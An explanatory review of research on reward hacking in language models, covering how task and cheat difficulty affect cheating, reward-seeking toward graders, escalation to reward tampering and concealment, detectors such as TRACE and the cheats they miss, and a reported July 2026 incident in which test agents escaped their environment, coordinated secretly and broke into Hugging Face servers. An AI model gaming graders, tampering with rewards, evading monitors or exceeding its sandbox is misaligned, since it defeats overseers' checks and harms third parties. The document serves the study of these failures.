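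Neither rule fits a real language model exactly, because the model uses the same parameters for every task. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a replicator-like equation for language models in which the change in one answer's probability also depends on updates from other prompts. Rewarding a cheat on one task can therefore make a similar cheat more likely on another, even one where the model had hardly ever tried it.

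A penalty for effort widens the difference in reward between cheating and honest work. Suppose honest work takes long enough to lose 0.1 in reward and the cheat takes almost no time. The difference grows from 0.8 to 0.9 on the hard task, but it doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 on the easy task, so the cheat spreads twice as fast there. Penalties for long answers may therefore do the most harm on tasks that the model can already do.

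### Easier problems delay cheating and sometimes prevent it

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) varied the difficulty of the training problems but kept the same way to cheat. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write programs that pass a set of tests. A program could also pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. They did not tell the model this.

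The three sets of training problems were the same size. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. Wong and colleagues repeated the training ten times on each set, with the problems in a different order each time, and classed a run as hacking once answers using the loophole outnumbered correct ones. This measures how training runs turn out, which is different from how often a finished model hacks.

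Without a monitor to detect cheating, all ten runs on the hard set and six of the ten on the easy set began hacking. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set, in 400-step runs. Among the runs that hacked, models trained on easier problems still scored 4% higher on average on a shared test with the loophole closed.

Ten runs per set is a small sample. If difficulty made no difference, all four of the runs that avoided hacking would fall in the easy group about 4% of the time. The delay is stronger evidence, since a difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. But the experiment covers only one small model and one loophole.

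Wong and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, which helps to explain the result. GRPO compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, here in groups of 16. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If only one attempt passes, by cheating, its score is 15/16 above the group's average. If 14 honest attempts also pass, the cheating attempt is only 1/16 above the average. GRPO then divides by the spread of the scores, which is the same in both groups, so cheating is reinforced 15 times as strongly on the problem that the model can't solve honestly. If all 16 attempts pass, the cheating attempt gets no reinforcement.

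The formula for two routes predicts the delay but not the four runs in which the model never turned to hacking. The starting success rates are 20% on the hard set and 49% on the easy set, so cheating gets 0.80 and 0.51 more reward than honest attempts and should spread about 1.6 times as fast on the hard set. Cheating should still take over on the easy set eventually, but little changed when Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps.

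The formula treats the success rate of honest work as fixed, but a model gets better at the task during training. Suppose practice halves the difference in reward every 55 units of time, and the cheat again starts at 1% of attempts. The cheat eventually spreads to 93% of attempts if the difference starts at 0.80, but stalls at about 5% if it starts at 0.51, because honest work catches up before the cheat becomes common. Making the problems easier can then prevent hacking altogether.

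Wong and colleagues similarly suggest that frequent rewards for correct answers keep the model's behaviour honest. Their training also discouraged large departures from the original model, which may have helped keep a cheat rare when it was spreading slowly.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model that earns reward by cheating may have learned only one trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second behaviour reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers "4".

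When the grader rewards only good work, a reward-seeking model does good work rather than cheating, and its behaviour looks the same as that of a model that follows its developers' intentions. The two models behave differently only when the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

Højmark and colleagues created such conflicts by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards code that builds lists in a compact form called a comprehension, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared them:

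grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when users prefer them)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law. The documents described only each party's preferences, not how an AI model behaves, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognised this as a test and gave the answer an evaluator seemed to want. Describing only the grader's preference would have been ambiguous, because a model might infer that users wanted the same thing.

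The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four stages of one RL run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, before any safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests and three features of coding style, grew from the early stages to the late ones, whichever party the grader was set against. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

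The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
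|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Only the documents in which the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much. This suggests that the model was already acting as if the grader rewarded finishing the task. The pattern also appeared in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

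Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it score well.

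#### When reward-seeking spreads

A habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward almost anywhere, so more varied training tasks should favour it over tricks that each work in only some of them. Suppose that every training environment has its own trick, which the model tries 1% of the time, and that the model tries to work out what the grader will reward 0.1% of the time. With a single environment, the trick gets ten times as much reinforcement as the habit at first. With 100 environments and the same total amount of training, each trick gets a hundredth of the practice, while the habit still gets practice in every environment. If all of that practice carries over between environments, the habit gets ten times as much reinforcement as any one trick.

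In this example, a habit that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments to keep up. *Physics of RL* finds a comparable trade-off in a more detailed mathematical model, where reward-seeking can win from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between reward-seeking winning and losing is roughly a straight line when starting probability and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

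*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) tries to make arguments like this quantitative. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against RL training of real models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

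Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson by adding training tasks on which that lesson fails. This works against a trick tied to one kind of task. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well on the new tasks too, so training won't penalise it.

The evidence that RL produces reward-seeking is still thin. The trend that Højmark and colleagues found comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the trend but did not find it. The test used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL with automatically checked rewards.

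Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking. The measurement could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Even so, the failed replication is evidence against the idea that RL automatically produces reward-seeking.

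### From small cheats to tampering

Learning one cheat can change how a model behaves on tasks where that cheat is useless. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used RL to train two models, which learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how these models responded to a grader's coding style preferences, using documents that never mentioned test files. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average grader gap for list comprehensions was 33 percentage points before the RL training and 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

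Small cheats can also lead to more serious ones. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), models first earned reward by echoing a user's political views. Later they could earn it by altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave the models access to a copy of their own code, including the part that calculated their reward, and some models rewrote that part.

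The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A model with ordinary helpfulness training and no practice at cheating never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tried about 140 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A tampering rate of 0.14% is high enough for RL to reinforce the behaviour. The experiment stopped before rewarding the tampering, but if training had continued in that last environment, every 100,000 attempts would have included about 140 cases of it, each with a higher reward than honest work could earn. The earlier cheats had led the model to try tampering, which it never did without them, so training could now strengthen it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tests what happens when the loophole is part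 of training. It describes four "vulnerability games", one of which allows reward tampering, and reports that models often learned to exploit the flaws without being instructed to.

In the 2024 experiment, the researchers also tried to reverse the tampering with training. Training the model to be harmless did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training it to stop flattering users reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it, even though flattery and editing code have little in common on the surface.

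To get these results, the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the models they were in training, and gave them a private space to plan. Anthropic did not claim that the models of the time would behave this way in realistic conditions.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues provided more realistic evidence in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using coding environments from Anthropic's real training process. They taught a model about possible hacks, through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it with RL. The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that had earned it no reward, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked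 as an agent.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists deception and autonomous cyberattacks among the other behaviours that research has linked to reward hacking. The researchers in the 2025 study had to tell the model about the hacks first, so their study is better evidence of what follows from hacking than of how often a model would discover hacks on its own.

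What a model learns from cheating also depends on whether it had permission. Using a technique called inoculation prompting, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. It still learned to hack, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. A likely explanation is that rewarding a model for a forbidden hack also rewards it for ignoring what its developers want, whereas a model with permission can hack and still be following instructions.

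Højmark and colleagues consider inoculation prompting only a partial remedy. They cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common fixes of this kind can leave the misbehaviour in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it. Permission to hack also doesn't change the difference in reward between hacking and honest work, so the hack can spread through training just as quickly.

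## Experiments that vary the difficulty of the task and of the cheat

Wong and colleagues changed the difficulty of tasks while a model was still learning. Experiments on models that have finished training are easier to interpret because the model stays the same while researchers change the conditions. The most useful of these experiments vary both how hard the task is and how hard it is to cheat.

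### Planted answers in word games and puzzles

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave language models text games to play, along with a simulated file system containing ways to cheat. In Wordle, the player has a few guesses to find a secret five-letter word. One planted file contains the word. Another contains the game's source code, which has a deliberate bug that fills in the missing letters correctly when a guess is too short. Software records every action, which shows whether a model opened the answer file or used the bug, so the researchers don't have to judge its behaviour themselves.

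Their first test varied the difficulty of three games over five levels, with both kinds of cheat available:

| Game | What changes | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Number of guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Number of disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the board | 5 | 50 |

The five models tested were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each played every level of every game 10 times, for 750 runs in total. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. In one transcript from the two-guess version of Wordle, a model reads the source code, notes how few attempts it has, finds the bug, plans to exploit it, and then also opens the answer file.

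The second test kept the task the same and varied the difficulty of the cheat. The task was to play Wordle, and the only way to cheat was to use the answer file. At level 0, the prompt gave the file's location. At level 1, the model had to list the contents of its home folder to find it. The next three levels moved the file into subfolders and surrounded it with more and more decoys, and level 5 also encrypted it and put the key in a separate folder. Each of the five models played 30 games per level, for a total of 900 games across all models. The hack rate fell steadily as the level rose for Claude, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini. Qwen and Kimi used the file in every game at level 0 and in none at any higher level.

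Together, these two results are the most direct test so far of whether models weigh the difficulty of the task against the difficulty of cheating. In the first test, the answer file is as easy to find with two guesses left as with six, so the higher hack rate on harder games suggests that models cheat more because honest play is worth less. In the second test, honest play is worth the same at every level and only the cheat gets harder. The hack rate rose in the first test and fell in the second, as this explanation predicts. If each model had a fixed tendency to cheat, the hack rate would not have changed in either test.

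The individual hack rates are imprecise. If a model's true rate is 50%, 10 games could easily show anything from 20% to 80%, so the trend across levels is more reliable than any one figure. Longer games may also explain some of the rise. Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and at least 127 with seven, so a model has many more chances to look through the files. But game length can't explain a rise in Wordle, where harder games are shorter.

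The results for Qwen and Kimi are harder to explain by effort alone. Their hack rate fell from 100% at level 0 to zero at level 1, even though finding the file takes only one more command at level 1. They may never have looked for a file that the prompt didn't mention, or they may have taken the directions at level 0 as permission to read it. Either way, the test changed the information in the prompt as well as how much work the cheat required.

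### Finding a cheat and using it again

In the cost model, finding a cheat takes a fixed amount of effort, which the agent spends once. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, removed the need for that effort by letting agents see a teammate's cheat. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When the shared record of submissions was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

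An accepted cheat shows other agents how to cheat, but it also suggests that they will get away with it. Vaid separated these effects by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly all agents copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most still copied one labelled "rejected", so knowing the method mattered even with a warning attached. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

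Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern within single agents. They had three of their models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, and repeated this 20 times per model. A model often took several games to discover the answer file, but once it had used the file, it almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the model had already done the searching, so using the file again took very little effort. In one transcript, Gemini considers whether the decrypted file that worked in the last game will work in the next. Some of the pattern may also be selection, because the runs with a first hack were probably those in which the model was already more prone to cheat.

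### More data makes honest prediction easier

A shortcut can also be in the data an agent works with. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to write programs that make predictions from tables of data. The agents tried to improve their score on a public test set, and the researchers checked the programs on a hidden set where the shortcut didn't work.

In one of the three tasks, the rows of the table come from a number of entities, such as users or devices. Each entity supplies four rows of training data and one row of the public test. The number to predict is

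target = signal from the row's features + fixed offset for the entity + noise

The features contain no information about the offset. An agent can get it by averaging the four training rows that carry the same entity's label, but this doesn't help on the hidden set, where all the entities are new. In the second task, the rows have no entity labels, but every public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. The third task has no honest solution because the labels are random coin flips, so no method has an expected score above 50% on new data.

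Two AI judges assessed 1,258 runs, and 57.1% of their verdicts classed the final program as a hack. The rate was 82.5% on the first task, 72.5% on the second and 16.3% on the coin flips. The rate fell as the tables grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that an honest signal is easier to fit with more data.

The design of the first task shows how large this effect can be. In a table of 100 rows, the 80 training rows come from only 20 entities, and rows from the same entity are almost identical. The agent therefore has about 20 distinct examples for estimating the weights of 50 features, which is too few. A table of 10,000 rows has 2,000 entities, enough for ordinary regression to recover the weights well.

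But the hack rate on this task did not fall with more data, probably because the extra data made an honest solution possible but still less accurate than looking up the entity. The signal accounts for 40% of the variation in the target, the offset for another 40% and noise for the rest. Even a perfect honest program captures only the signal, so it leaves 60% of the variation unexplained, while looking up the entity leaves only about 25%. The honest program's typical error on the public test is therefore about 55% larger than the lookup's, however much data it has.

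The overall fall therefore came from the other two tasks, one of which has no signal to fit. On the coin flips, an agent that tries many programs will soon find one that scores well above 50% by luck if the table has 20 test rows, but with 20,000 rows luck will rarely add more than about a percentage point. BaitBench's results are consistent with the idea that cheating depends on how much effort it takes compared with the task, but they are weaker evidence than the Wordle tests because the size of the table affects the shortcut as well as the honest work.

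### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made honest success impossible by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The prompt told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated. The benchmark has 349 impossible tasks from SWE-bench, which involves fixing bugs in real software, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. Each task has two versions, one that changes an expected answer and one that adds a test contradicting an existing test.

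When one expected answer in each task was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Honest success was impossible in both cases, so something else must explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the agents had file-editing and other tools for SWE-bench but none for LiveCodeBench.

Within SWE-bench, agents cheated *more* on tasks that had been easier in their original form. Harder games lead to more hacking, but honest work can't succeed on any of these SWE-bench tasks, so their original difficulty affects how hard it is to cheat and not the value of honest work. Zhong and colleagues point out that a hard task may involve many files, which an agent may need to understand even to find a shortcut. Their measure also counts only cheats that pass the tests, so failed attempts to cheat on hard tasks don't raise the rate.

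The result is therefore closer to the second Wordle test, in which making the cheat harder lowered the hack rate. It also shows why it matters that Roth and colleagues planted their cheats. In ordinary work, a task and its shortcuts may get harder together, in which case it isn't clear whether a harder task will lead to more cheating or less.

Restricting access to the tests was a more direct way to make cheating harder. When agents could read the test files but not change them, cheating fell, especially for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. Agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

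#### Letting the agent stop

In the standard setup, an agent that failed the tests received feedback and had to keep trying for a fixed number of turns. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38% and slightly improved performance on solvable tasks.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a set phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The researchers offered no reward for stopping, so in the cost model this option is more like accepting honest failure as a legitimate end to the task than rewarding it.

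The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. If cheating depended only on having no acceptable alternative, all three models should have responded similarly.

### Detecting a cheat by how little thought it takes

If cheating is easier than doing the task, a model that cheats should need less reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used this idea to build a detector called TRACE. It cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and measures how much reward the answers earn. A model that has found the answer in the prompt can give it almost at once, while a model that is solving the problem usually needs most of its reasoning before it can answer correctly.

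The TRACE score is the area under a graph of average reward against the share of its reasoning that the model was allowed to use. If early answers earn full reward 90% of the time wherever the reasoning is cut off, the score is 0.9. If the average reward rises linearly from zero to one as the model uses more of its reasoning, the score is 0.5. The detector flags responses that score above the model's average from before RL training, when the researchers assume it was not cheating.

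The length of the reasoning is a poor guide because a cheating model can write a long justification for an answer it already has. In one experiment, each maths problem's ID number was also its correct answer. A trained model worked out a different number, then switched to the ID. Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of cheats a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. In one set of tests, TRACE scored almost 1.0 on maths, compared with about 0.7 for the other monitor, and 0.6 on code, compared with less than 0.1.

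TRACE detects low effort, not cheating itself, so it should miss cheats that take a lot of effort. In ImpossibleBench, for example, o3 passed two contradictory tests by writing comparison code that behaved differently after a particular operation. A trick like this may take more thought than an honest fix. If TRACE interrupts the model halfway through its reasoning, the model won't have worked out the trick yet, so its reward will rise late, as it would for honest work.

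A model that knows the answer to an easy question but keeps writing will also get a high TRACE score, even though it isn't cheating. The method is also unreliable if the model was already cheating before training, since this raises the threshold. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) retested TRACE in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* and found F1 scores of about 0.6 on code and on multiple-choice logic problems. Their own detector, which examines how a response would change the model's parameters, scored about 0.8 on both.

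The TRACE study also made a cheat harder during training. For example, the prompt might give 3×3+3 instead of the answer 12. Models took longer to learn to use the hint when it needed more steps of arithmetic, but in every version they ended up earning nearly full reward, because the arithmetic was still easier than the problem itself. The extra steps did make the cheat more visible, since models tended to write them out in their reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning may therefore catch some of the laborious cheats that TRACE misses.

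### Pressure and prohibitions

If models chose between honest work and cheating only by expected value, pressure to succeed should increase cheating on hard tasks and reduce it on easy ones. In the earlier worked example, influence beat honest work by 65 points on the hard task. Doubling the value of approval widens that gap to 105, because influence is more likely to win approval. On the easy task, honest work is more likely to win approval, so its lead grows from 35 points to 65.

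Roth and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt. One told the model to win, another promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and a third also said that a different model would replace it if it failed. The choice of prompt made little difference to the hack rate, though Claude and Gemini hacked somewhat less under pressure. The published rates are averages over three games, so opposite effects on easier and harder games could have cancelled out. The threats also may not have changed the models' incentives, because a model has no obvious stake in a punishment that exists only in a prompt. Its behaviour may depend more on what earned reward in training.

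Instructions not to cheat had a clearer effect. Roth and colleagues found that telling models to follow the rules reduced hacking and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, but some hacking remained. In BaitBench, a warning against shortcuts that wouldn't work on new data lowered the hack rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

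The effect was much larger in one part of ImpossibleBench, the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, where GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt told the model to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Some of the difference may therefore come from removing the contradiction, in which case the 92% partly measures confusion about what the user wanted. The Wordle tests are similarly ambiguous, because the ordinary prompt mentions the file system and doesn't forbid reading other files.

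Ambiguity can't explain all of the hacking. In 59% of the 681 BaitBench runs that both judges considered hacks, the agent identified the shortcut in its own notes or questioned whether the method was valid. Where an agent hacked both with and without the warning, it called the approach invalid in its notes in 9.7% of runs without the warning and 26.5% of runs with it.

Threatening to punish *cheating*, unlike threatening to punish failure, makes the cheat itself less attractive. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told 22 models working on cybersecurity challenges that they would fail automatically if they used any method on a prohibited list. Attempts to cheat fell by about three-quarters on average, although four models cheated more. The prompt also spelled out what counted as cheating, so the penalty may not explain the whole drop. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026)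 extends the planted-cheat method to realistic terminal and coding work, and tests whether prompts can also prevent cheats that their writers didn't anticipate.

### Different models, same opportunities

The difficulty of the task and of the cheat can't easily explain why models differ so much on the same tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

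Models from a single company can differ widely too. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

These differences reflect what might be called disposition, meaning how readily a model cheats compared with another model when the task is equally hard for both and so is the cheat. Gray Swan's figures don't isolate disposition, because the same task can be easy for one model and hard for another. A more capable model may cheat less simply because it can do the work, but it may also cheat more because it is better at finding cheats.

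Roth and colleagues report how often each of 12 models won the games in which it didn't hack, which partly checks whether honest ability explains the hack rates. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Codex both won about 52% to 53% of these games, averaged over four types of cheat, but their hack rates were 8.5% and 23.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 also had similar win rates, 58.3% and 56.9%, but their hack rates were 9.5% and 25.9%. Honest ability doesn't explain these gaps, though skill at finding the cheats might explain some of them.

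Another comparison holds the effort of finding the cheat roughly constant. In the two-player games, Roth and colleagues put two files in the same folder. Models could read one to see the opponent's private instructions, or write to the other to insert text into what the opponent saw. On average, they read the first in 17.5% of runs and wrote to the second in 3.8%. Writing takes slightly more work and its benefit is less certain, but the difference is still consistent with models being more reluctant to interfere with an opponent than to look at leaked information.

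#### How cost and disposition combine

Treating disposition as an added difficulty of cheating helps predict a model's behaviour only if that difficulty is the same across situations, and the evidence suggests it often isn't. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but opened hidden answer files in 10%. GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file, yet it exploited bugs in the games' code in 28% of runs. A model may treat some shortcuts as forbidden and others as clever play, so a single "honesty" score will predict its behaviour poorly on a new kind of cheat.

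A model's disposition to cheat also affects how easily an experiment can detect the effect of difficulty. Suppose a harder task multiplies the odds of cheating by about seven for every model. A model that cheats 1% of the time on the easy task will cheat about 7% of the time on the hard one, while a model that starts at 50% will reach about 88%. A test with few runs could miss the first change, even though both models' odds rose by the same factor.

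The experiments suggest that the difficulty of the task and of the cheat mainly explains how a given model's behaviour changes. A model cheats more when honest work becomes less likely to succeed and less when the cheat becomes harder to find. Differences in disposition and ability are needed to explain why models' baseline rates of cheating vary so much. In BaitBench, the hack rate differed by 23 percentage points between the smallest and largest tables, and by 55 points between the agents that hacked least and most. The 55-point gap overstates differences in willingness, because Kimi K2.5, the agent with the lowest rate, recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the agents' rates differed by about 30 points, which is not much more than the effect of table size.

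A model's disposition to cheat may come partly from training tasks on which cheating took less effort than doing the work. Habits rewarded during training can carry over to tasks where the relative effort is different, so a trained model that cheats on an easy task may be repeating what worked on harder ones.

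## The July 2026 ExploitGym incident and its unsolvable tasks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to do this. They were trying to pass a security benchmark, and most of the tasks they discussed with each other were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Unlike in the Wordle tests, where researchers had planted the cheats, the agents found these cheats themselves.

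ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each one, the agent gets software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

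OpenAI invited researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reviews about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from July 7 to 13. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

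### Why a laborious cheat was worth the effort

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links the agents' behaviour to the difficulty of their tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

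Part of this gap comes from how long the agents ran. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one that can't solve it keeps going and has more time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when they were allowed more reasoning.

The attack took hundreds of agents days of work and required them to find several previously unknown security flaws. Much smaller obstacles reduced cheating in the Wordle tests, but there the agents could still win honestly. An agent with an impossible ExploitGym task gained nothing by working on it honestly, so it lost little by spending the rest of its budget on cheating, even if that took a great deal of work. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was beyond its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

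Training may also have taught the research model that tasks like this can be passed. In one training task OpenAI describes, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and earned the reward. RL can reinforce only out-of-bounds attempts on a broken task like this, because no others can succeed. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

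But difficulty alone doesn't explain the break-in. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

### One cheat for many tasks

The agents had different tasks but the same grader, so they could share the one-time work of developing a general cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They believed they still had to convince the grader that they had obtained the flag properly, and they divided up that work. While it was active, one agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent.

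The board also made some experiments worthwhile that would have been useless to an agent working alone. When an agent submitted its answer, it could try to learn how the grader worked, but its run would be over by the time the result arrived, so only other agents could use it. Experiments like this could ruin the volunteer's chance of passing, so recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or expected the grader to fail them anyway. One agent with a very large budget hesitated before agreeing: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

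Another agent had planned to try tampering with the grader as it submitted its flag, but dropped the plan minutes beforehand after making a similar calculation. It was more than 90% confident that the flag was right, so it estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases, with perhaps a 20% risk of spoiling the submission.

Sharing the effort explains why developing the cheat was worthwhile for the group, but not why individual agents contributed. An agent that cared only about its own score would have done better to let others do the work. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, and some agents described their contributions as altruistic. OpenAI thinks the agents' unauthorised communication grew out of training in which they worked in teams. The agents often cooperated clumsily, duplicating work and clashing over shared tools. By July 13 they had not found a general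 way to pass the check they believed they faced.

### A mistaken belief about the grader

Some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes checking both that the flag is correct and that the agent used the intended flaw to get it. The task instructions also said that other methods would fail. But OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the one it already had. Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve any agent's score.

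An agent's choice depends on the rewards it expects, which may differ from the real ones. Suppose approval is worth 100 points, and an agent believes that the flag by itself has a 5% chance of passing, while a convincing fake solution has a 30% chance but takes effort worth 10 points. The agent expects 5 points from the flag and 20 from the fake after subtracting the effort, so it works on the fake. If it knew that the flag was enough, it would submit the flag and stop.

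In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, most agents cheated less when threatened with failure for cheating. On ExploitGym, agents with impossible tasks responded to that threat by looking for a more elaborate cheat, since admitting failure would have earned them nothing. Telling them that the grader checked only the flag might have prevented the break-in, but only because they could have succeeded with a simpler cheat.

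The same belief made honest work seem pointless even on tasks where it might have succeeded. Agents that had seen their flag expected the grader to find it in their records and disqualify them, even if they later solved the task properly. They called themselves "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

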